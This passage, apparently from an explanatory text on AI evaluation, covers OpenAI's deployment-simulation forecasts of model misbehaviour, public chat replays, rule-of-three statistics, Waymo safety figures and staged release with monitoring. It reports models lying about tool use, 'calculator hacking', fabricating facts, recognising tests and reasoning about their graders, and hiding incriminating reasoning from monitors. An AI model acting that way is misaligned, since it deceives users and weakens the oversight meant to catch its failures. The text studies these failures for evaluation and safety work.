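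To test whether the pattern holds for AI, researchers would need results from one version of a system at many sites, with the same variables recorded and reliable correct answers at each. The developers who tested the invented scan reader at ten clinics have nearly everything they need. They could predict each clinic's failure rate from each of the others, which gives 90 predictions, and count how many of the intervals contain the measured rate. The predictions wouldn't be independent, since each clinic appears in 18 of them. The developers could get more evidence by separating kinds of failure, such as missed tumours and false alarms, then using some kinds to estimate the usual ratio of hidden to visible shift and the rest to check it.

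## Can a new model's failures be predicted by replaying real use?

Evaluators can avoid some of the guesswork of correcting a test by running a new system on what users brought to the old one. The developers of the invented scan reader, for example, could run version 2 on every scan that clinics sent to version 1 last month. The test would then include blurred scans, metal implants and scans from old machines as often as they appeared in use, even if nobody had thought to list them.

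A language model is harder to test this way because what a user types depends partly on the model's earlier replies. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by keeping the opening of a real conversation and having the new model write only the next reply.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method and test it on the company's own models. They choose a message at random from all those that users sent to an older model, keep it and everything before it, and delete the rest of the conversation. The new model then answers that message in an environment that imitates the real product. For example, a user might have asked the older model whether a landlord could keep a deposit, then asked about the deadline for complaining. If the researchers choose the second question,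 the new model receives it along with the first question and the older model's answer.

Once they have many thousands of such replies, the researchers run an automated audit that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has described yet. They add any important discoveries to their list of known kinds. For each kind they write instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply shows that misbehaviour, and from then on they leave the instructions alone. If the grader flags *K* of *N* replies, the forecast is

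$$\text{forecast rate} = \frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1}$$

The added half keeps the forecast from being exactly zero. With no flagged replies among 100,000, it would be 0.5 per 100,000.

After the release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They check whether new kinds of misbehaviour appeared, whether the known kinds rose or fell in frequency as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

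### The GPT-5 forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released in that order and reason before they reply. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

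The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April 2026, after the release but the day before they first looked at the real rates.

For comparison, they used difficult prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on such prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of disallowed content, including those with no difficult prompts, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

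The gap between the simulation's 92% accuracy and the difficult prompts' 54% is partly due to three cases about extremism. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on that topic, so those prompts couldn't predict whether failures would rise or fall, and the researchers counted this as wrong in all three cases. Without these cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Counting them is fair, because a test that every model passes can't predict an increase in failures. But ten cases are too few to tell how much better the simulation is when both methods make a prediction.

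Forecast and real rates also agreed fairly well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, and the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, a pattern already visible in the old model's records.

The only new kind of misbehaviour for the audit to find was what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. The audit found this behaviour in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so it would have given a warning in time. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking was the most common misbehaviour the researchers measured in that model, and the audit may still miss something rarer or better hidden.

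For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of failure. The researchers concluded that no new kind affected more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the audit catches every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and its success in detecting one common behaviour is weak evidence for that.

### A simpler forecast: nothing changes

Anyone with the old model's records can forecast, with no extra work, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often. Williams and colleagues had predicted that deployment simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support their prediction. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

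| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use (the "nothing changes" forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

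To score a forecast, the researchers used a penalty that is smallest when the forecast rate *p* equals the observed rate *θ*:

$$-\big[\theta \log p + (1-\theta)\log(1-p)\big]$$

This rule penalises a twofold error much more heavily when the behaviour is common, so a few frequent kinds determined the result. The simulation would have had the better average score if its poor forecast for fabricated facts had been left out. Without its excellent forecast for lying about tools, "nothing changes" would have won by a much larger margin.

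If the two methods were equally good, the difference in penalty for each kind could just as easily have gone the other way. To calculate the p-value, the researchers reversed these differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations were at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual result.

Williams and colleagues' registered analysis favoured the simulation, with p = 0.20, but a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. The corrected analysis still favoured the simulation over the difficult prompts (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had also corrected the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Those estimates were also a weak baseline, since each had to be derived from a line through only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the estimate was 0.7 cases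 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

The simulation did much better on the kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It came closer than "nothing changes" for 8 of those 11, but for only 3 of the other 9. The comparison on those 11 favours the simulation, because "nothing changes" is wrong by at least that factor in every case. An evaluator also can't use the result to decide when to trust the simulation, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. OpenAI's announcement and The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* both emphasise the kinds that changed and leave out the failed comparison across all 20.

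"Nothing changes" has an obvious weakness of its own, which is that it can never warn anyone. Lying about tools more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and only the simulation predicted it. An evaluator could try to combine the two forecasts by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the two models' simulated rates, so that a constant bias in the simulation cancels out. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which gives

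$$56.0 \times \frac{36.5}{37.6} \approx 54$$

This is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the simulation's forecast of 36.5. But the same calculation doesn't improve every forecast. It would have made the one for non-violent wrongdoing worse, at about 8 instead of 12.

### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of only about three. A company that relied on the simulation would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became more common.

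A forecast like this can go wrong because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, after its release, on openings from its own real conversations. If *r*(5.4→5.2) is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, and *r*(5.4→5.4) its simulated rate on openings from its own, then

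$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{\text{real rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed mix}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{\text{real rate}}}_{\text{unfaithful environment}}$$

The first factor compares the same model in the same simulator on two sets of conversations. The second compares the simulator with reality on the same kind of conversations. The two factors can partly cancel out. If the changed mix of conversations halves an estimate and the simulator inflates it by 80%, the forecast is only 10% too low, even though both parts of the method have failed.

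If the simulated environment had matched real use perfectly, the largest error for any of the 20 kinds would have been about 2.5-fold. Flaws in the environment must therefore have multiplied the error for calculator hacking by at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking also depends on a browser tool, so even a small difference in how the simulator offered that tool could plausibly have changed how often the model misused it.

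This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can repair a simulator but can't stop users' behavior from changing. They can also check the simulator before a release by running the old model through its own past conversations and comparing the simulated failure rates with the real ones. A close match is reassuring but not conclusive, since a new model may use the tools differently and run into simulator faults that the old one never encountered.

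The mix of conversations matters too. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to its instructions for the model rather than from users. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

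### Tools that another model imitates

An AI agent can call hundreds of tools in one task, and many of the results depend on files and services that have changed since the task was recorded. Letting an unreleased agent use the live systems would defeat the purpose, because it could cause the damage that evaluators want to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. The simulator could read the record of the original task, look up past responses from similar tools, and read some network services without changing anything. It could also run many commands in a copy of the code from the time of the task. If the agent asked for a list of files, for example, the simulator could get the true list from the copy. If the agent tried to send a message, the simulator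 could write a plausible confirmation without sending the message.

The researchers then showed another language model a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the imitator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4 and may overlook the same flaws. The original record is also least useful when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, which is presumably when evaluators most want to know what it will do.

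As a more direct check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, and the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. They then used the method on GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports slightly more misbehaviour than with GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly all of it low in severity. For instance, GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own or started making changes when the user had only asked a question.

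### Does the model notice that the conversation is a replay?

OpenAI's agents heeded fewer warnings in tests than in real use, partly because they misjudged the purpose of the tests. A replayed conversation should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, because a real user wrote the messages.

To measure this, Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of those in each traditional test. Its reasoning suggests it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it flagged mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

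The researchers also looked for metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or overseen. This occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Most of this evidence comes from chat, which is relatively simple to replay. Someone replying to an online posting of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* pointed out that tool errors and other surprises can make a model say it is being tested, in real use as well as in simulation. A simulator that produced too few errors would then understate how often the model suspects a test.

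### What old conversations leave out

The method assumes that people will use the new model roughly as they used the old one. If the new model can do tax returns and the old one couldn't, people will start asking for them, but few of the replayed conversations will include one. A new tool or a news event that changes what people ask about creates a similar gap. The four GPT-5 models were fairly similar, so their results don't show how well the method would work after a large jump in ability.

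A replay also can't capture how users would respond to the new model, because the older model wrote all the earlier replies and the new one writes only the last. If the new model agrees slightly too readily, a real user might become more convinced of a bad idea with every exchange, and after twenty replies the conversation could be unlike any of the old ones. Williams and colleagues simulated several exchanges in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That suggests the problem is small for the common misbehaviour they measured, though slow effects like this would be easy to miss.

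Many conversations were missing from the start. The researchers used only those of people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, and except in the tool experiment they left out Codex as well. People may well choose a temporary chat for exactly the subjects they would rather not have on record. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies in the included conversations and 50 in the others, and the others make up 30% of use. The overall rate is then

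$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 50 = 22$$

or more than twice the forecast, even if the forecast is perfect for the conversations it covers.

Grader errors are harder to notice because the same graders produce both the forecast and the "real" rate used to check it. If a grader misses half of all cases both times, the two rates can match even though both are half the true rate. False alarms matter even more when misbehaviour is rare. If 10 replies in 100,000 are bad and the grader catches them all but also flags 0.02% of the harmless ones, it will report about 30 cases, of which 20 are false. OpenAI's process for removing personal details from conversations may cause a similar problem, by making its graders report fabrications that the model didn't make.

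Many of the graders for deception also depend on reading the model's reasoning, a method that may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, but some of the drop in flags could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

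Replaying real conversations will mostly miss very rare harms. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for this, which is a form of reweighting. It would help only if the old conversations contain something that triggers the failure, so red teaming and targeted tests are still necessary.

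### Checking forecasts in later releases

A forecast is most valuable if somebody later compares it with what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates because it had changed its simulation so much.

OpenAI's harassment forecast fell from about 56 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of that fall must come from a change in how the company measured harassment. When OpenAI simulated both models with the newer method, it found no significant difference.

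For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another rather than with real use. It predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of about 40% in bad responses about mental health. It treated changes with p below 0.1 as significant and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so with ten categories it should expect about one false alarm. OpenAI also reports that its simulation of GPT-5.5 had a median error of 1.2-fold. This is encouraging, but it measures only how closely the simulated environment matches the real one. It excludes any error from a changed mix of conversations, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.5-fold error of the earlier forecasts.

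### A public substitute for private conversations

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations private, but outside researchers can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

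Replaying old public chats predicts a new model's failures better than one might expect. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. WildChat still brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The grader had much more trouble recognising when a model was concealing its uncertainty.

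Predictions from WildChat are much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold for a group of eight kinds that includes all six, so the two figures were probably averaged in different ways. Larger errors for the six are still plausible, because WildChat's short chats from 2023 contain little that resembles an agent's work.

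A public collection of chats also lets researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, so the agreement might mean that ordinary chats provide some information about serious risks. Sheahan and Carroll think it equally possible that both rankings mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up.

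They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework" when it rates OpenAI models. Switching the judge to o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The same concern applies to all the forecasts above, since OpenAI studied its own models with its own graders on conversations that only it can see. Outsiders could repeat the WildChat experiment with another company's grader at modest cost. To check the forecasts against real use, they would also need to run that grader on a sample of the developer's private conversations after a release.

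## How should a system be released when rare failures cannot be ruled out?

Replaying old conversations mostly misses very rare harms, and so does any other test of a practical size. Developers still have to decide whether to release the system. To decide sensibly, they need to know how much they can conclude from a record without failures, and how to limit the damage if failures appear later.

### What a clean record proves

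Suppose the developers of the invented scan reader will accept at most one dangerous misreading in 10,000 scans, where a dangerous misreading means reporting a scan as healthy when it shows a tumour. They test *n* scans and find no such error. If the true rate is *p* and the scans are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

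$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the resulting formula the rule of three. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the developers need about 30,000 scans without a dangerous misreading. If they find one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and they need about 47,000 scans. If they find two, it becomes 6.3 and they need about 63,000.

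The 30,000 scans put an upper bound on the failure rate per scan, but a patient may care more about the share of tumours missed. If 1% of the scans show a tumour, the test included only 300 tumours, and the program could still be missing one tumour in 100.

Scans from the same clinic are not independent, as in the ten-clinic test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests a standard correction, which is to divide the number of cases by

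$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group. If the 30,000 scans come from 30 clinics with 1,000 scans each, a correlation of just 0.001 makes them worth about 15,000 independent scans. The limit then rises to about 2 in 10,000. The correction is only approximate for rare failures, as Kaur acknowledges.

### Driverless cars in 2016 and now

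The best-known calculation of this kind, in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than US road traffic in 2013, which killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

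Safety would be easiest to demonstrate if the cars had a perfect record. If they caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to demonstrate a 20% reduction in injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe before people started using them.

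Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and an equally deadly fleet would have a 5% chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be barely enough to start drawing conclusions about the fleet's death rate, and the total is only about 2% of the 11 billion miles.

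The evidence about injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 55, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

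Waymo calculated the latest figures itself, though Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results provide little evidence of how they would perform on a snowy mountain road.

Kalra and Paddock were largely right that evidence of safety would have to come from public use. According to eWeek, Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and therefore much of its record comes from carrying paying passengers.

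### How far a clean test should change anyone's mind

The rule of three shows which failure rates a clean record makes implausible. Kaur asks a slightly different question, which is how much a clean record should shift somebody's belief between two particular rates. If the system fails at rate *p*₁ when it is risky and *p*₀ when it is acceptable, then *n* cases without a failure multiply the odds that it is risky by

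$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Suppose a risky model gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to 1 in 2,000. A test with no harmful replies multiplies the odds that the model is risky by 0.77. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be risky or acceptable should then lower their estimate of the chance that it is risky from 50% to 44%. One harmful reply would have raised the estimate to 61%.

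The same 520 prompts are very informative about common failures. If a risky model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, passing all 520 lowers the chance that the model is risky from 50% to about 7%. Safety benchmarks can therefore be good evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred cases, but very poor evidence about those that happen once in ten thousand. Kaur rejects the view that they are nearly worthless for this reason.

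After 30,000 clean scans, the chance that the invented scan reader fails once in 10,000 scans rather than once in 20,000 would drop from 50% to 18%. Whether that is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing the risky version would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying the acceptable one, Kaur's method requires the odds that the reader is the risky version to fall to 1 in 100, which takes about 92,000 clean scans.

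Developers can often get the evidence they need from a smaller test if they include more cases on which a risky system would fail and an acceptable one wouldn't. Suppose they worry that the scan reader misses small tumours in scans from old machines. A version with this fault would miss 5% of them, and a sound version 0.5%. If the developers test 200 such scans and the scan reader finds every tumour, the odds that it has the fault fall by a factor of about 10,000. If only one scan in 1,000 is of this kind, a random sample would need about 200,000 scans to shift the odds as much.

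Kaur makes the same point about red teaming. Suppose an expert's attack succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack lowers the chance that a model is risky from 50% to 10%. In the example with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same drop would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. But if the attack also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed attacks are weaker evidence than one failed attack in the first case. These illustrative percentages show why a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test. Kaur also warns that if an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, they count as one attack rather than a hundred separate trials.

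To use this method, evaluators need to know how often their test catches a system that has the fault. They can measure this by planting a fault, as with the auditor agents, but Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports the result. A selective test also covers only the fault that somebody suspected, so the 200 scans from old machines don't test for failures involving children or metal implants.

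### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each case failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how close each case came to failing. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses once might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour.

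They estimate this probability for every query in a small test and study the highest values. If *Q(n)* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, they find that roughly

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fit to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. That last query would produce the behaviour in about one attempt in 60, even though the test might not have contained a single harmful answer.

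Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used small subsets to predict the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they predicted from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

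A tenfold error is large for a safety decision, since a forecast failure rate of 0.1% could mean an actual rate of 1%. But without the forecast, developers who saw no failures in testing would have had no warning.

Tiny probabilities can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, even though an attacker could not rely on any single query.

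The results come from Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now old. Most of the results concern the probability that a model outputs one specific harmful sentence, rather than any useful instructions. The researchers also extrapolated by a factor of at most about a thousand, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day.

The hypothetical scan reader always gives the same answer to the same scan, so it has no elicitation probabilities of this sort. Its developers could try the idea with its confidence scores instead, by checking how close it came to calling a tumour healthy. Whether those scores follow a similar curve is an open question.

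### The assumption behind every calculation

Each of these methods assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and warn that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Kaur gives a short proof of why the assumption matters. If a kind of case almost never occurs in the test but almost always occurs in deployment, a system that fails on exactly those cases will nearly always pass the test and nearly always fail in use. So unless something is known about how the test relates to deployment, a test without failures, however long, places no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

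Kaur also compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and one other, with 9,089 real chatbot queries to see how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble what attackers type, which this comparison didn't cover.

A system can exceed a strict limit on failures even if its test left out only a small share of real cases. Suppose 2% of a clinic's scans come from a machine that was not in the test, and the hypothetical scan reader dangerously misreads one in 100 of them. Those scans alone add 2 dangerous misreadings per 10,000 of the clinic's scans, twice the limit of 1. A Good–Turing estimate can suggest how often new conditions will turn up, but only in cases from the same source as the test cases.

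### Releasing the system in stages

Since no test removes this assumption, a cautious developer can release the system on a small scale first, to limit the harm if the assumption proves wrong. For the invented scan reader, the developers could first limit use to the conditions they have tested, such as adults scanned on five listed machine models at clinics where a radiologist reads every scan the same day. The software should reject other scans automatically, because a busy technician may not remember the list.

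The program then reads every scan, but nobody at the clinic sees its answers, and the radiologists work as before. Ten clinics that each take 100 scans a day would supply 30,000 scans in a month. If the program's true rate of dangerous misreadings is 5 in 10,000, about 15 will appear in the records without affecting any patient.

A silent run has two main gaps. The developers judge the program by comparing it with the radiologists, so a tumour that both miss may go unnoticed for months. The run also can't show how radiologists would respond to the program's answers, such as whether they would start to skim the scans it labels healthy.

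The next stage is therefore a live trial at a few clinics. If it goes well, the developers can add more clinics, then more kinds of machine or patient. Changing one of these at a time leaves fewer possible causes for any new problem. The developers also need to count scans and failures separately for each new condition. If 600 of 30,000 clean scans come from a newly added machine, the rule of three supports only an estimate that the failure rate for that machine is below 0.5%.

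Later stages can fail even when every earlier one went well, because some problems depend on the number of users. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's cars overloaded the people confirming their decisions. A staged release also has to be reversible. Participants in NIST workshops pointed out that this is impossible for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

### When to stop a stage

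Suppose the silent run showed no dangerous misreadings, but once radiologists start to rely on the hypothetical scan reader, such misreadings reach patients in 5 of every 10,000 scans. A live stage of 30,000 scans would then produce about 15 of them, so the developers need a rule that stops the stage after the first few.

The table compares three rules by the chance that the program completes the stage without being stopped, for a developer whose limit is 1 in 10,000.

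| True rate of dangerous misreadings | Stop at the first, 30,000 scans | Stop at the third, 30,000 scans | Stop at the third, 63,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | over 99% | 97% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 81% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 5% | 42% | 5% |
| 5 in 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

All three rules almost always stop the program whose rate is 5 in 10,000. On average, its first dangerous misreading comes after about 2,000 scans and its third after about 6,000. At most three patients are affected before the stage ends, if someone notices each error immediately.

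The rules differ more for better programs. Stopping at the first error is strict enough to establish the limit, but it stops a program with half the error rate the limit allows 78% of the time. Stopping at the third error stops good programs less often, but a program exactly at the limit completes 30,000 scans 42% of the time, so completing the stage doesn't establish the limit. Extending the stage to 63,000 scans solves this but more than doubles its length.

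The developers need to choose the rule before the stage begins, because after the first misread scan they may be tempted to call it unusual and keep going. Suppose they plan to run 30,000 scans and stop at the first error, but instead extend the stage to 47,000 scans after one error and to 63,000 after a second. Each extension seems justified by the confidence limit for that number of errors. But a program whose error rate is exactly at the limit would pass 9% of the time instead of 5%, because it has three chances to pass.

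A stopping rule also depends on how quickly errors come to light. If the trial clinics take 1,000 scans a week and a missed tumour becomes apparent only after 13 weeks, they will have used the program on another 13,000 scans by then. At a rate of 5 in 10,000, that means six or seven further dangerous misreadings. During the first live stage, a second radiologist should, within a day or so, reread every scan that the program classifies as healthy. This is expensive, but it protects the patients in the trial and reveals errors soon enough for the stopping rule to work.

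### What monitoring misses

Monitoring has to continue after the last stage, when fewer people check each answer. NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), collects the difficulties that practitioners described at three workshops in 2025, along with those in 87 papers. It does not measure how common each difficulty is.

Rao and colleagues cite work reporting that, after release, the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. Users' complaints are a poor substitute. A workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and some affected people may not know that they can report a problem. Harm can also be spread so widely that no individual notices it.

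Missed errors weaken the rule of three directly. If monitoring detects a share *d* of dangerous misreadings, a record of *n* scans with no known error puts the true rate only below about

$$\frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If a clinic detects one in five of the hypothetical scan reader's dangerous misreadings, the true rate could still be 5 in 10,000 after 30,000 scans with no known error. A clinic that stopped checking for misreadings would record none, whatever the true rate.

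Another problem is drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in how well a system performs. Counting rare failures is a very slow way to detect it. Suppose the scan reader's rate of dangerous misreadings doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000 at clinics that together take 10,000 scans a month. The clinics would expect two errors a month instead of one, and could easily take a year to be sure of the difference. Common signs, such as the share of blurred scans or how often radiologists disagree with the program, change more visibly. A clinic can set a threshold for each sign and investigate when it is crossed. But these signs may stay the same while a rare failure becomes more frequent. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment, as a warning before the first harmful answer.

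A failure that involves several systems can go unnoticed when the records are split between organisations. For example, a scan may be in one hospital's archive, the program's answer on the developers' server and the final diagnosis in another hospital's files. Staff may also use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Rao and colleagues add that human reviewers may not keep up when a system spreads quickly, and that some models may behave differently when they detect monitoring. The organisations best placed to report incidents sometimes have commercial reasons not to.

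Safeguards also hide what a system would have done next, which is the blind spot OpenAI acknowledged. Kalra and Paddock describe how car developers dealt with the same problem during road tests. A trained operator took control when a failure seemed imminent, and the developers later analysed whether the car would have crashed otherwise, which is useful but yields only an estimate.

For example, suppose the invented scan reader makes 10 dangerous misreadings in 10,000 scans, and a radiologist corrects nine of them before they reach the patient. If the clinic records only final diagnoses, it will see one error. A manager might conclude that the program is reliable enough to work alone, but without the radiologist, ten times as many errors would reach patients. The clinic should therefore save the program's original answers as well as the corrected ones, and judge the program by the original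 answers.

### When earlier evidence stops counting

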